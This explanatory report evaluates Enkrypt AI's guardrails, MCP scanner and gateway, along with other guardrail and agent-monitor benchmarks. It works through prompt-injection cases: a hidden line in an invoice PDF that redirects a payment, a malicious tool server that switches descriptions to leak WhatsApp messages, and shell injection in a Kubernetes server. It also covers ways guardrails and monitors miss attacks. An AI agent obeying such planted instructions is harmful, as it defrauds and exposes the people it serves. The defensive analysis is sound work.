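Enkrypt AI advertises its *Comprehensive AI Security Platform* on Amazon's software marketplace as a "set it and forget it approach" to scanning and protection. The company's service for AI developers does better by testing every new version and keeping past failures as permanent tests. Each round also needs some new prompts, because developers can fix the 12 failures they know about without fixing whatever caused them.

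## How do the guardrails work, and how well do they perform?

A guardrail is meant to stop attacks that red teaming missed. It works while the invoice agent is running, so it has to act quickly and usually without human review. As a result, it will let some poisoned invoices through and block some good ones.

Anaconda says in *Ship Safer AI Faster* that Enkrypt AI's guardrails stop attacks in real time and "learn from each prompt". It gives no figures there for how many attacks they catch, how many harmless requests they block, or how long they take. The best public evidence is *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, April 2025), a paper that came out more than a year before the purchase. It compared 22 guardrails or guardrail versions, two of them from Enkrypt AI. All five authors worked for the company, and two of them founded it.

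### A score, a classifier or a second model

One common design is a scoring service, which a large provider runs on its own computers. The customer sends it a piece of text, and the service calculates a risk score by a method the customer can't see. Azure Content Safety, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and OpenAI's Moderation API work this way, and Kuamr and colleagues put Enkrypt AI's own service in the same group. If S(y) is the score for a text y, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the threshold, the rule is:

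allow y if S(y) ≤ τ, and block y if S(y) > τ

With a threshold of 0.5, an invoice that scores 0.3 goes through and one that scores 0.8 doesn't.

A small trained classifier follows the same rule, but customers can often run it on their own machines. Developers usually start from BERT, a type of small language model that is good at sorting text but can't hold a conversation. They train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless until it can estimate how likely a new text is to be harmful. These classifiers are fast, but they can't reason much about context, so they may confuse a question about fraud with an attempt at it.

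The other design uses a second language model as a judge. The judge receives written instructions with the text and outputs "accept" or "reject", so there may be no threshold. A bank can change its policy by rewriting the instructions, without training anything. Kumar and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions: a short list of ten forbidden subjects, a longer one with definitions and examples, and one that made the judge reason through four steps first.

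Some products combine these methods. NeMo Guardrails, from the chip company Nvidia, turns a prompt into a list of numbers, finds the most similar stored examples, and uses them to determine what should happen next. It may call a language model three times in the process (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024, *Safeguarding Large Language Models*).

In Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the guardrail checks what the model writes, but their instructions to the judges are about what the user asks, and mostly about whether the user wants help with something illegal or harmful. In the invoice example, the user is an honest clerk who wants a bill paid. The attack is in the PDF, and the damage happens in the payment call. A guardrail can be very good at spotting people who ask about nerve gas and still be poor at catching this kind of attack.

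### Counting the mistakes

Kuamr and colleagues define three costs of a guardrail:

residual risk = P(allowed | harmful)

false positive rate = P(blocked | harmless)

added delay = E[Δt]

The vertical bar means "given that", so residual risk is the chance that a harmful text gets through. E[Δt] is the average extra time that the check takes. (They also define a loss of usefulness, the average drop in the quality of the model's answers after filtering, but their results tables have no figures for it.)

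Suppose a company runs 1,000 invoices through a guardrail, and 50 of them are poisoned. The guardrail blocks 45 of the 50 and also 19 of the 950 good ones. The residual risk is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, and the false positive rate is 19 ÷ 950, or 2%.

Most comparisons squeeze the results into one number, F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked items that really were harmful, here 45 ÷ 64, or 70%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail blocked, here 90%. The formula is:

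F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 0.79 for the invoices. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low when either precision or recall is low, so a guardrail can't get a good score by blocking everything or nothing. But F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a guardrail makes. Kumar and colleagues report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for finding harmful items and the F1 for finding harmless ones, weighted by how many of each are in the set.

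### How did Enkrypt AI do in its own comparison?

Kumar and colleagues used five sets of attacks. SAGE comes from Enkrypt AI's own method for writing test prompts. WildJailbreak and XTRAM come from outside the company, and XTRAM focuses on prompt injection. Enkrypt AI put together the other two. One contains very long prompts with the attack buried or scattered inside, and the other contains advanced jailbreaks that had already worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

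| F1 on attacks | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Long prompts | Advanced jailbreaks | XTRAM | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI service | 0.904 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.048 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed prompt | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.574 | 0.990 | 0.945 | 4.5 s |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.978 | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.974 | 0.937 | 0.69 s |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.994 | 0.854 | 0.20 s |
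| Azure Content Safety | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.773 | 0.077 | 0.816 | 0.07 s |

Claude scored better on four of the five sets but took more than 90 times as long. If the invoice agent needs ten checks per invoice and handles 300 invoices one after another, Claude adds almost four hours to the night's work and Enkrypt AI adds under three minutes. Four hours may be fine for a job that runs overnight, but a customer in a chat window won't wait 4.5 seconds before the model starts to answer.

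Azure rarely flags ordinary harmless text, so its score of 0.010 on SAGE implies that nearly everything in SAGE is an attack. Enkrypt AI's score of 0.904 therefore means that it caught about 82% of those attacks, while Claude caught about 97%. The other attack sets may contain a fair number of harmless prompts, so their scores can't safely be converted to catch rates in the same way.

The harmless prompts also came in five sets. Arena and NoRobots are ordinary requests, and Awesome is a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts. PHTest and the Guardrails AI set contain harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about medicine or law. If these sets contain only harmless prompts, as Kuamr and colleagues describe them, the F1 scores convert into false positive rates:

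| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Arena | NoRobots | Awesome | PHTest | Guardrails AI set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI service | 5% | 4% | 1% | 15% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed prompt | 3% | 1% | 3% | 23% | 29% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 25% | 3% | 18% | 13% | 53% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 10% | 4% | 94% | 12% | 62% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 32% |

Bedrock's 94% has a plausible explanation, although it looks like a mistake. Many of the Awesome prompts tell the model to act as somebody else, such as a translator or a job interviewer, and many jailbreaks begin the same way. Azure does well because it flags very little, harmful or not. *Poly-Guard* (2025) offers some outside support for the direction of these figures. In two of its tests on harmless legal material, Azure flagged nothing, while Bedrock flagged 11% and 5.5%.

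### Did the home team have an advantage?

Enkrypt AI chose the competitors, wrote or collected three of the five attack sets, and sells one of the products tested. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the company's own material doesn't seem to have favoured its service everywhere. The service came 17th of 22 on SAGE, one of the company's own sets, but 12th on WildJailbreak and fifth on XTRAM, which are both outside sets.

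On the long prompts, however, Enkrypt AI's service scored a perfect 1.000, and the next best, NeMo, scored 0.840. Averaged over all five attack sets, Enkrypt AI ranks first of the 22, just ahead of NeMo, but without the long prompts it ranks tenth.

Some guardrails read only a fixed amount of text, for example 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words), so an attacker can put the harmful part of a long prompt after that point. A company that sells protection against this has good reason to test for it, but it will probably do well on a test it wrote for a weakness it already knew about. Here, one such test determined who came first.

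The comparison is also old. It used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large as judges, and their makers have since released much stronger models. Enkrypt AI has presumably improved its service too. The table gives a fair picture of early 2025, though it comes from an interested party, and a customer choosing a guardrail now would need new figures. The gap in speed is the result most likely to still hold, since a small specialised program does much less computing than a large model.

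### Is there really no free lunch?

"No Free Lunch with Guardrails" ranks products and also proposes that any attempt to minimise residual risk will "necessarily" make a guardrail less useful or less convenient. The title refers to mathematical theorems showing that no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. The paper offers no comparable proof for guardrails and calls its claim a hypothesis.

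For a single guardrail with a threshold, part of the trade-off between residual risk and false positives follows from logic. Lowering the threshold can only add to the blocked texts, so residual risk falls or stays the same, and the false positive rate rises or stays the same. A guardrail can avoid the trade-off only if it scores every harmful text above every harmless one, because a threshold set between the two groups would then make no mistakes.

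Real guardrails fall well short of that. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors of prompt injection, and the best had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data. But it wrongly flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that mentioned security, system prompts or similar subjects. They tried the full range of thresholds on all three detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of these prompts. The best detector often gave high scores to the harmless prompts it flagged, so moving the threshold a little didn't help.

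The researchers also trained the detector on 419 more harmless lookalikes. Its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A vendor could do the same by accident and, if it tested only on its own prompts, honestly report that it had almost eliminated false alarms.

Despite the trade-off within a single guardrail, one guardrail can outperform another on everything the paper measured. In Kumar and colleagues' data, Enkrypt AI's service scored higher than Guardrails AI's product on all ten sets, covering both attacks and harmless prompts, and was about seven times as fast, though it may have cost more.

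When the GPT-4o judge got the detailed instructions instead of the short ones, it did better on all five attack sets and slightly worse on all five harmless sets, as the hypothesis predicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved on every attack set, by up to nine points, but its scores on the harmless sets hardly changed, and one went up.

Later comparisons by other researchers found similar results. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave a range of models the same items from seven public tests, about half harmful and half harmless. In general, models that raised fewer false alarms missed more harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. However, GPT-5.4 mini also flagged about 10% and missed only 19%. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one F1 point of a leading rival at finding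 harmful content and flagged less than half as much harmless content. The guard's developers made these measurements themselves, as Enkrypt AI did for its own guardrails, but the result is plausible.

The data show a trade-off among the settings of one guardrail and a loose one across the guardrails tested, but they don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. This matters in practice because a vendor who believes in "no free lunch" has an easy excuse for a high rate of false alarms.

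### Why most alarms can be false

Even a guardrail with very low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company gets 1,000,000 requests in a month, and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its guardrail catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. (The numbers are hypothetical, but 2% is about what the tables above suggest for ordinary prompts on a good guardrail.)

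| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Allowed | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms are right, or 4.5%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are malicious:

precision = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

This doesn't show up in tests because they usually contain about as many attacks as harmless items. In a test with 1,000 of each, the same guardrail would catch 950 attacks and raise 20 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.09 on the company's real traffic. For half of its alarms on that traffic to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

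Computer security researchers have long known about this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) traces it to Axelsson's work in 2000 on detecting intruders in computer networks. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that the paper examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. None of the eleven varied that share to test the effect of rarer attacks. Shire and Kim calculated that their best detector would have a precision of 7% at 999 harmless requests per attack, the ratio in the example above.

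Whether 4.5% is bad depends on what happens after an alarm. If the guardrail blocks the request, it refuses 19,980 legitimate requests. If a person reviews each alarm for 30 seconds, the reviews take about 174 hours, roughly a month's work for one employee. That might be worthwhile, because the employee looks at 2% of the requests and sees 95% of the attacks, far more than a random sample of the same size would contain. But when 21 out of 22 alarms are false, reviewers tend to start approving requests without checking them properly.

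A company can also send the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate guardrail. Suppose a large model takes 4.5 seconds per request, confirms 97% of the attacks it checks, and wrongly confirms 3% of the harmless requests. If its mistakes are independent of the first guardrail's, about 920 real attacks and 600 false alarms remain, so around 60% of the remaining alarms are correct. The average delay across all requests is still only about 0.14 seconds, because the large model checks so few of them. However, the company now misses 78 attacks a month instead of 50. The real gain would probably also be smaller, since different guardrails often flag the same harmless requests.

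None of this helps much unless a company knows how many of the requests it receives are malicious, and most don't. They could start finding out by running a guardrail for a few weeks without letting it block anything and having someone check a sample of its alarms.

### What changes with agents?

Most guardrails started out as filters for chatbots that checked questions and answers. An agent also produces tool calls, which look more like code, and a harmful call may contain no suspicious words. For example, whether "Pay €4,800 to this account" is harmful depends on whether the account is the right one.

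Guardrails have mostly performed poorly in independent comparisons on agents, though none of those described here seems to include Enkrypt AI's. For *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,000 records of agents at work and planted a fault in most of them, from a prompt injection to a made-up value in a tool call. Amazon Bedrock correctly classified 54% of the unsafe records and 64% of the harmless ones, where random guessing would get about 50% of each. Google's service correctly classified 86% of the unsafe records but only 20% of the harmless ones, flagging the rest as unsafe. However, several of the planted faults were ordinary programming errors that Amazon and Google don't claim their products can find, and Bedrock's percentages seem to be based on only about 25 records per category.

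Chen and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models consistently outperform specialised guardrails at this work, but their yes-or-no results show a smaller difference than that suggests. The best general-purpose model averaged 63% across unsafe and harmless records, and the best specialised guardrail averaged 60%. Many general-purpose models scored around 50% because they flagged nearly everything.

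Changing the question made much more difference and took only a few extra lines of instructions. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, passed no more than 14% of the harmless records when it had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". It passed 84% when it had to name the broad type of risk, if any. It judged 83% of the unsafe records correctly, roughly the same as before.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in guards trained on conversations. On three sets of complete agent records, Meta's Llama Guard 3 was right 47% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 55%, compared with 83% for GPT-5.4. In another test, which checked one tool call at a time, Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe calls (an F1 of 0.0). It still got about 71% of the calls right, because most were safe and it passed practically everything. A vendor's accuracy figure alone therefore doesn't show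 whether a guard catches unsafe calls.

Zheng and colleagues then trained their own small guard, giving more weight during training to whichever mistake it was making more often. Attacks on working agents succeeded 77% less often than with no guard, while the agents' success rate on normal tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. Compared with ordinary training, the balancing raised success on normal tasks by up to 6.7 points and the attack success rate by only 0.3 points. The result needs independent replication, but it suggests that some false alarms come from how people train guards and aren't inevitable.

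False alarms also add up over the steps of a task. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents another guardrail for agents, counts a whole run as flagged if the guardrail flags any step. This is sensible because one flag is enough to stop the job. If the invoice agent needs ten checks per invoice and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of good invoices will trigger at least one. Out of 300 good invoices, about 55 would be put on hold, compared with six if each needed only one check.

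A guard can also raise a false alarm over an attack that has already failed. Suppose the agent reads the hidden line in the PDF, ignores it, and prepares a correct payment to the usual account. The guard should allow the payment, but *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that many guardrails flag a harmless tool call when there is a prompt injection anywhere in the agent's history. The company may still want an alert about the invoice, but a guard that can't tell an attempted attack from a successful one will also stop agents that did the right thing.

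Good results on one kind of agent may not carry over to another. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another. All of them did about as well as chance, including types that had been nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same collection. The detectors had apparently learned the habits of whoever wrote the examples. A business with its own tools and suppliers in effect produces a new collection of records, so a vendor's test results may be a poor guide to how well the guardrail will work there.

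AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, did better. It isn't trained on particular attacks. Instead, it shows a language model what the user asked for and what the agent has done, and the model judges whether the newest step serves a goal that didn't come from the user. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on finished sessions, with two models as the judge. With Llama 3.3, it caught 90% of hijacked sessions in the second collection and wrongly flagged 17% of normal ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be right. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged only 4%, so about a third of its alarms would be right at the same 2% rate. On the first collection, however, it flagged 31% of normal sessions with Claude, and only about one in twenty alarms would be right. A stronger judge can help, but the false alarms depend at least as much on what the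 agent normally does.

Checking whether an action fits the request seems better for the invoice agent than searching for suspicious words, but it could still miss the fraud. AlignmentCheck doesn't process what the tools return, so it could only compare a clerk's request to pay an invoice with the agent's payment of one. The account number would look like any other. It might detect that the agent had skipped the supplier database, but only if its input included the requirement to check there.

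A fixed rule would do better here, and it doesn't need a score or a threshold. Software can compare the account number in the payment call with the one in the database, and Enkrypt AI's MCP gateway can hold the payment if they differ. The rule would still hold payments on some legitimate invoices, because suppliers do change banks, but someone in finance ought to check those anyway.

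## How does Enkrypt AI check the tools that agents call?

Comparing an account number with the supplier database only helps if the database lookup returns the right number. That lookup is a tool on an MCP server, which a stranger may have written. Enkrypt AI's scanner examines MCP servers before a company uses them, and its gateway then controls what passes between the servers and the agent.

### What happens when an agent calls a tool

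A model never contacts a server directly. A part of the agent called the MCP client does it instead. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tools, the client begins by requesting a list of what the server offers. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. For the invoice agent, one entry might contain:

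```
name:         find_supplier
description:  Look up a supplier's approved bank account.
input:        supplier_name (text, required)
```

The client adds the list and the user's request to the model's input. The model picks a tool and writes its name and inputs, such as "find_supplier" and "Müller GmbH". The client sends this to the server, which runs its code and returns the result, usually as text. The client adds the result to the model's input, and the model decides what to do next.

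On 28 July, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, announced a change that makes this traffic easier to control. Clients and servers no longer open a session first, so each request is self-contained, and web requests carry the tool's name in a header. A gateway can now block a forbidden tool without reading the rest of the request, though it still has to read the body to check an amount or an account number.

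An MCP server can have the same bugs as any other program, but they are more dangerous there because the inputs come from a model that may have just read a fraudster's PDF.

The other risk comes from the text that the server sends back, because the model receives it in the same input as the company's own instructions. That text includes the tool descriptions, so a hostile server can influence the model before the agent calls any of its tools. A server can also label a tool as read-only when it isn't, and under the specification, clients should not trust such labels unless they trust the server.

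An attacker can combine the two weaknesses. For example, a hidden line in an invoice can cause the model to write a malicious input, which a badly written server then runs.

### What does the standard require?

Authentication means checking who is calling, and authorisation means deciding what they may do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. It recommends, but does not require, that servers reached over the web follow its rules. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent should instead take any passwords or keys from that machine's settings.

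On servers that adopt the rules, every request must carry an access token, a digital pass unrelated to the tokens that models read. The server must check that the pass is meant for it, so a pass for the supplier database won't work on the payment server. A pass can be limited to certain actions, such as reading files.

The specification's tools section also requires servers to have proper access controls, validate every input and limit how often clients can call a tool. This is partly compatible with authorisation being optional, since a server on somebody's laptop can rely on the laptop's login. But a server that ignores all of these rules will still run. The specification only recommends asking a person to confirm sensitive actions, so an agent that pays invoices without asking anyone can comply with it.

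The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, reported that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't separate users who may read data from users who may change it. The protocol's July revision tightened some of the rules on how clients obtain access tokens, but authorisation is still optional.

### The faults that the scanner looks for

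Command injection happens when a program builds a command from text it received and passes it to the shell, the part of an operating system that runs typed commands. Suppose a tool converts invoices to plain text, and one file is called "Smith & Sons.pdf". An ampersand can separate two shell commands, so the shell tries to convert a file called "Smith" and then run a program called "Sons.pdf". Here the conversion fails, but an attacker could choose a file name with a real command after the ampersand.

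In path traversal, a caller reaches files outside the folder that a tool is supposed to use. In most systems, two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so a caller who includes them might get a tool for reading invoices to return payroll files from another folder.

Authorisation is often missing because the developer forgot to add a check. For example, a clerk might request expense claim 1041, which is her own, and then 1042, which belongs to a colleague. The server checks that she is logged in but not whose claim it is, so it returns both.

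An example of prompt injection is an agent that starts writing to the finance department in French because the notes on a supplier's record say "please reply in French". Enkrypt AI's *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025) counts passing outside data straight to the agent as a possible prompt injection. The risk is real, but email readers and web search tools are meant to pass on outside data, so such a finding may describe the tool's purpose rather than a mistake in its code.

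Resource exhaustion happens when a request uses so much memory or computing time that the server slows down or crashes. A request for "all invoices" might load ten years of them if the server has no limit per page. This can happen without an attacker, because a model that gets an error may repeat the call.

### The Kubernetes server

Enkrypt AI's main example in that October 2025 post is an MCP server for Kubernetes, which is software that runs programs across many machines. Administrators control Kubernetes by typing commands into a program called kubectl. The server, written by a developer with the username feiskyer, lets an agent run those commands.

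The model writes a kubectl command as one piece of text, and the server passes all of it to the shell. As in the "Smith & Sons" example, the shell can treat part of the text as a separate command, so anyone who can influence the text can add commands that have nothing to do with Kubernetes. Those commands run on a machine that controls a company's systems. Enkrypt AI reported 26 vulnerabilities in the server, 13 of them critical command injections.

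It estimated that the repair would take about two hours. The server should pass the command as a list of separate items, such as `["kubectl", "get", "pods"]`, without using the shell. The operating system then starts kubectl and gives it the other items as plain text, so an ampersand has no special meaning.

That repair stops an attacker from starting other programs, but kubectl alone can do plenty of damage. The server had settings to forbid changes and deletions, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025), it checked only the first word of a command, so a deletion could follow a harmless command in the same text. Without the shell, commands can no longer be chained this way, but the server would still need a reliable list of permitted kubectl actions. A read-only Kubernetes account would be safer still, because Kubernetes would then refuse any deletion the server sent.

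According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025), the shell fault entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 15 September 2025, more than three weeks before Enkrypt AI's post, which doesn't mention the entry. The entry confirms that the fault was real, but not that the scanner found something nobody else knew about. Enkrypt AI had been scanning for three months by then and may well have found the fault independently.

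Its severity is less clear. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025) gives it 9.8 out of 10, as Enkrypt AI did, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 3.7, or "low". Tenable's score applies if an attacker can reach the server over a network without logging in. If the server runs only on an administrator's laptop, the attacker has to trick the agent first. A company should therefore assess the severity for its own set-up before relying on either number.

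The number of reported faults also varies. Enkrypt AI's product page lists five issues for the same server, not 26. The developer may have repaired some, or the scanner may now group related findings. For example, thirteen command injections could be thirteen tools that all use the same unsafe function.

### Four layers of scanning

The scanner checks a server's configuration, code, tool definitions and network connections. The configuration check covers whether the server requires a login, cuts off calls that run too long, has only the permissions it needs and runs in a sandbox, an isolated space without access to the rest of the machine.

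The scanner checks the code for faults like the one in the Kubernetes server. It also checks the tool definitions for hidden instructions, tools that can do more than their descriptions suggest, and signs that the server may swap its tools later.

The network check covers open ports, weak encryption and servers that will fetch any web address they receive. For example, a tool for looking up exchange rates might fetch the office printer's status page, which outsiders can't normally reach. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

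Enkrypt AI describes its method as "agentic static analysis". Static analysis means examining code without running it, and "agentic" presumably means that a model does some of the reading. A model could notice that a tool is described as giving access to "your own files" although its code never checks who owns them, which an ordinary code scanner would probably miss. But Enkrypt AI overstates the difference when it claims that ordinary scanners miss the vulnerabilities that matter in MCP servers. Passing outside text to a shell is one of the best-known programming mistakes, and ordinary scanners have checked for it for years.

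In its October post, Enkrypt AI advertises 98% "accuracy" on critical vulnerabilities, but its product page advertises a 98% "detection rate". These are different measures, and as with guardrails, a high detection rate is of little use unless the false positive rate is low.

The scanner can read public code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. According to Enkrypt AI's *MCP Hub API Documentation*, it can also connect to a running server and analyse its tools. This is useful when the code isn't public, but the scanner can then presumably check only what the server exposes. For example, it could read the description of a kubectl tool but not the shell command behind it.

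A scan's results can also depend on the login used, because MCP allows a server to offer different tools to callers with different permissions. A scan with a junior clerk's access may miss tools that a finance director's agent can use, so the customer should scan with the same access the agent will have.

Scans are also public by default. A bank that tests its own server should mark the scan as private, or other users of the platform may be able to see the server's unfixed faults.

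### What the gateway controls

The gateway acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real servers, so a company can add it without rewriting either. According to Enkrypt AI's *What is Secure MCP Gateway?*, the agent connects with a key that identifies a user and a project. The gateway loads the project's settings, runs any guardrails on the request, forwards it to the right server and checks the answer on the way back.

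Permissions are probably the gateway's most useful feature. A company could let its invoice agent look up suppliers and prepare payments, but leave the tool that releases payments off the list of permitted tools. An invoice containing malicious instructions might still cause the model to try to release a payment, but the gateway would refuse the call even if it didn't recognise the attack.

Rate limits are less helpful against fraud. The invoice agent needs to prepare almost 40 payments an hour to process 300 invoices in eight hours, so any limit low enough to contain a fraud would also stop normal work. Rate limits work better against an agent stuck in a loop, which might make thousands of calls.

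The gateway also logs requests and responses. After a bad payment, the company can look up which user's agent called the tool, what account number it sent, and what the server returned. The logs will contain bank details, so they need protecting too.

The protection a customer gets depends on the settings. In Enkrypt AI's sample configuration, the guardrails are off and no tool is forbidden, which makes sense for a trial with a harmless test server. But a company that adds its real servers and changes nothing else will get logins and logs without any filtering.

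Enkrypt AI's *Enkrypt Secure MCP Gateway*, an FAQ about the product, also advertises rate limits for each tool and cryptographic signatures on tool descriptions. The sample configuration has settings for timeouts but none for rate limits or signatures. They may be set elsewhere, and a customer who wants them should ask for a demonstration.

The same document says the gateway can run fully offline. Enkrypt AI's own guardrails still need a connection, because the gateway runs them by sending text to the company's detection service. A bank that can't send invoices to an outside company would have to use something simpler, such as keyword filters.

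The NSA considers security proxies for MCP limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data. It didn't assess Enkrypt AI's product.

### What can a scan catch that a gateway can't?

According to Enkrypt AI, a malicious server called postmark-mcp-server let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. It worked properly and its tool descriptions were accurate, but it secretly forwarded every email it handled. Users didn't know until researchers exposed it and the repository was taken down.

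The theft took place inside the server, so a gateway would have picked up only the agent's request to send an email and the server's confirmation that it had sent one. A scan of the tool descriptions alone would have missed the theft too. A scan of the server's code would have had a better chance of catching it, because the code had to contain the instruction to send the emails elsewhere.

(Enkrypt AI's gateway can run a server in a sandbox that restricts its network access. But an email server has to reach its email service, and if the stolen copies go out the same way, the traffic looks normal.)

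A gateway with the right rule can catch problems that depend on a particular call, such as a payment to a fraudster, even if a scan found no fault in the payment server.

The gateway can also detect how servers affect each other, which a scan of one server can't. In a demonstration in Enkrypt AI's *How Enkrypt’s Secure MCP Gateway and MCP Scanner Prevent Top Attacks* (2025), a test server returned a poisoned answer, and the agent tried to pass it to a second server. The company had turned off the guardrails for the first server, so the gateway let the answer through, but it blocked the call to the second. Enkrypt AI wrote this attack itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the gateway would block other people's attacks.

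The gateway can't control traffic that bypasses it. Enkrypt AI claims that the gateway blocks unregistered servers because all MCP traffic must pass through it, but the company using it has to enforce this, for example by blocking direct connections on its network. Otherwise a developer can connect an agent straight to a server. The NSA recommends regularly scanning the network for unapproved servers.

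### Servers that change after approval

A scan covers a server only as it was when scanned. The author may publish a new version the next day, and some set-ups install new versions automatically. If the server runs on the author's own machines, the author can change it without the customer installing anything. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a trusted server turns malicious.

The NSA describes a demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server gave a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description manipulated the agent into exposing the user's messages through the WhatsApp server, which never changed. A scan on the day of installation would have found only the harmless description.

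MCP allows a server's tool list to change, and the server can notify clients when it does, but a malicious server can omit the notification. The NSA also warns that a server users have already approved can often gain new abilities without new approval.

Scanning more often shortens the period of risk. If a server can turn malicious at any time and the company scans every 30 days, the change will go unnoticed for 15 days on average, long enough to process about 4,500 invoices at 300 a night. With daily scans, the average is half a day. Both figures assume that the scan catches the change, but a server that turns malicious only on its third use might look harmless every time the scanner connects.

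A company can also check for changes directly. It can store a hash of each tool description, a short code calculated from the text, and compare it with a new one before each use:

block the tool if H(description now) ≠ H(description at approval)

Changing even one letter almost certainly changes the hash, so this would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. It wouldn't catch a server that kept its description and changed its code. The company can also hash the code of packages that run on its own machines, but not the code of a server on somebody else's.

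Enkrypt AI recommends hashing tool descriptions, sending alerts when they change, and pinning versions, which means using one exact version until somebody approves another. Its gateway also keeps a copy of each server's tool list for four hours by default. That may delay a poisoned description, but if the server's code changes, the next call will run the new code.

Pinning a server to one version delays fixes as well as attacks. A company that had pinned the Kubernetes server to version 0.1.11 would have kept the shell flaw until someone approved a fixed version, so it would need to scan new versions soon after release.

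## Are 73% of MCP servers really vulnerable?

The true share is probably lower than 73%, if "vulnerable" means that an attacker could exploit a fault to do something the server's owner doesn't allow. The figure in Anaconda's announcement appears to be the share of servers on which Enkrypt AI's scanner reported at least one problem, and scanners report many problems that turn out to be harmless. Researchers who checked whether such faults were real have usually found much lower shares.

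### What did Enkrypt AI count?

On 4 August, Anaconda wrote that Enkrypt AI had scanned more than 268,000 tools on 25,000 MCP servers in the previous two months and found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities, affecting 73% of the servers. That is about 11 tools and six reported vulnerabilities per server, or almost eight per affected server.

Anaconda didn't give an error rate or say how severe the findings were, what counted as a vulnerability, or how Enkrypt AI chose the servers. The choice of servers matters because many public MCP servers are hobby projects that hardly anyone runs. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 valid projects from six online catalogues and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned.

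The nearest thing to a published method is the scanner's product page, where Enkrypt AI explains that it sorts findings into four bands by severity score, from critical (9.0 and above) to "minor issues" (below 4.0). If the August total includes all four bands, a server with one minor issue counts toward the 73%. Scan results are public by default, so outsiders could check a sample.

People can't have checked many of the findings before the announcement. Checking all 143,000 at ten minutes each would take about 24,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for 75 people, far more people than Enkrypt AI seems to employ.

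A modest error rate could have a large effect on the 73%, because one false alarm is enough to make a server count as affected. Suppose every server has 11 harmless tools, and the scanner wrongly flags a share *f* of them. If its mistakes are independent, the share of servers with at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − *f*)¹¹

This is 43% when *f* is 5%, and 72% when *f* is 11%. A scanner that was right about 89% of harmless tools could therefore produce nearly all of Anaconda's 73% without finding any real faults. Enkrypt AI's scanner does find real faults, as it did in the Kubernetes server, but we can't tell how many from the 73% alone.

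### Three sets of figures

Enkrypt AI and Anaconda have published three sets of figures from the scanner in about a year:

| | October 2025 | August 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers scanned | 1,000 | 25,000 | 64,000 |
| Findings | about 5,200 | 143,000 | 103,000 |
| Findings per server | 5.2 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Servers with a critical fault | 32% | not given | not given |
| Servers with any fault | not given | 73% | 48% |

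The first two sets are fairly consistent. The earlier figure of 32% counts only servers with critical faults, so the 73% reported ten months later doesn't mean that the share of vulnerable servers more than doubled. The number of findings per server hardly changed.

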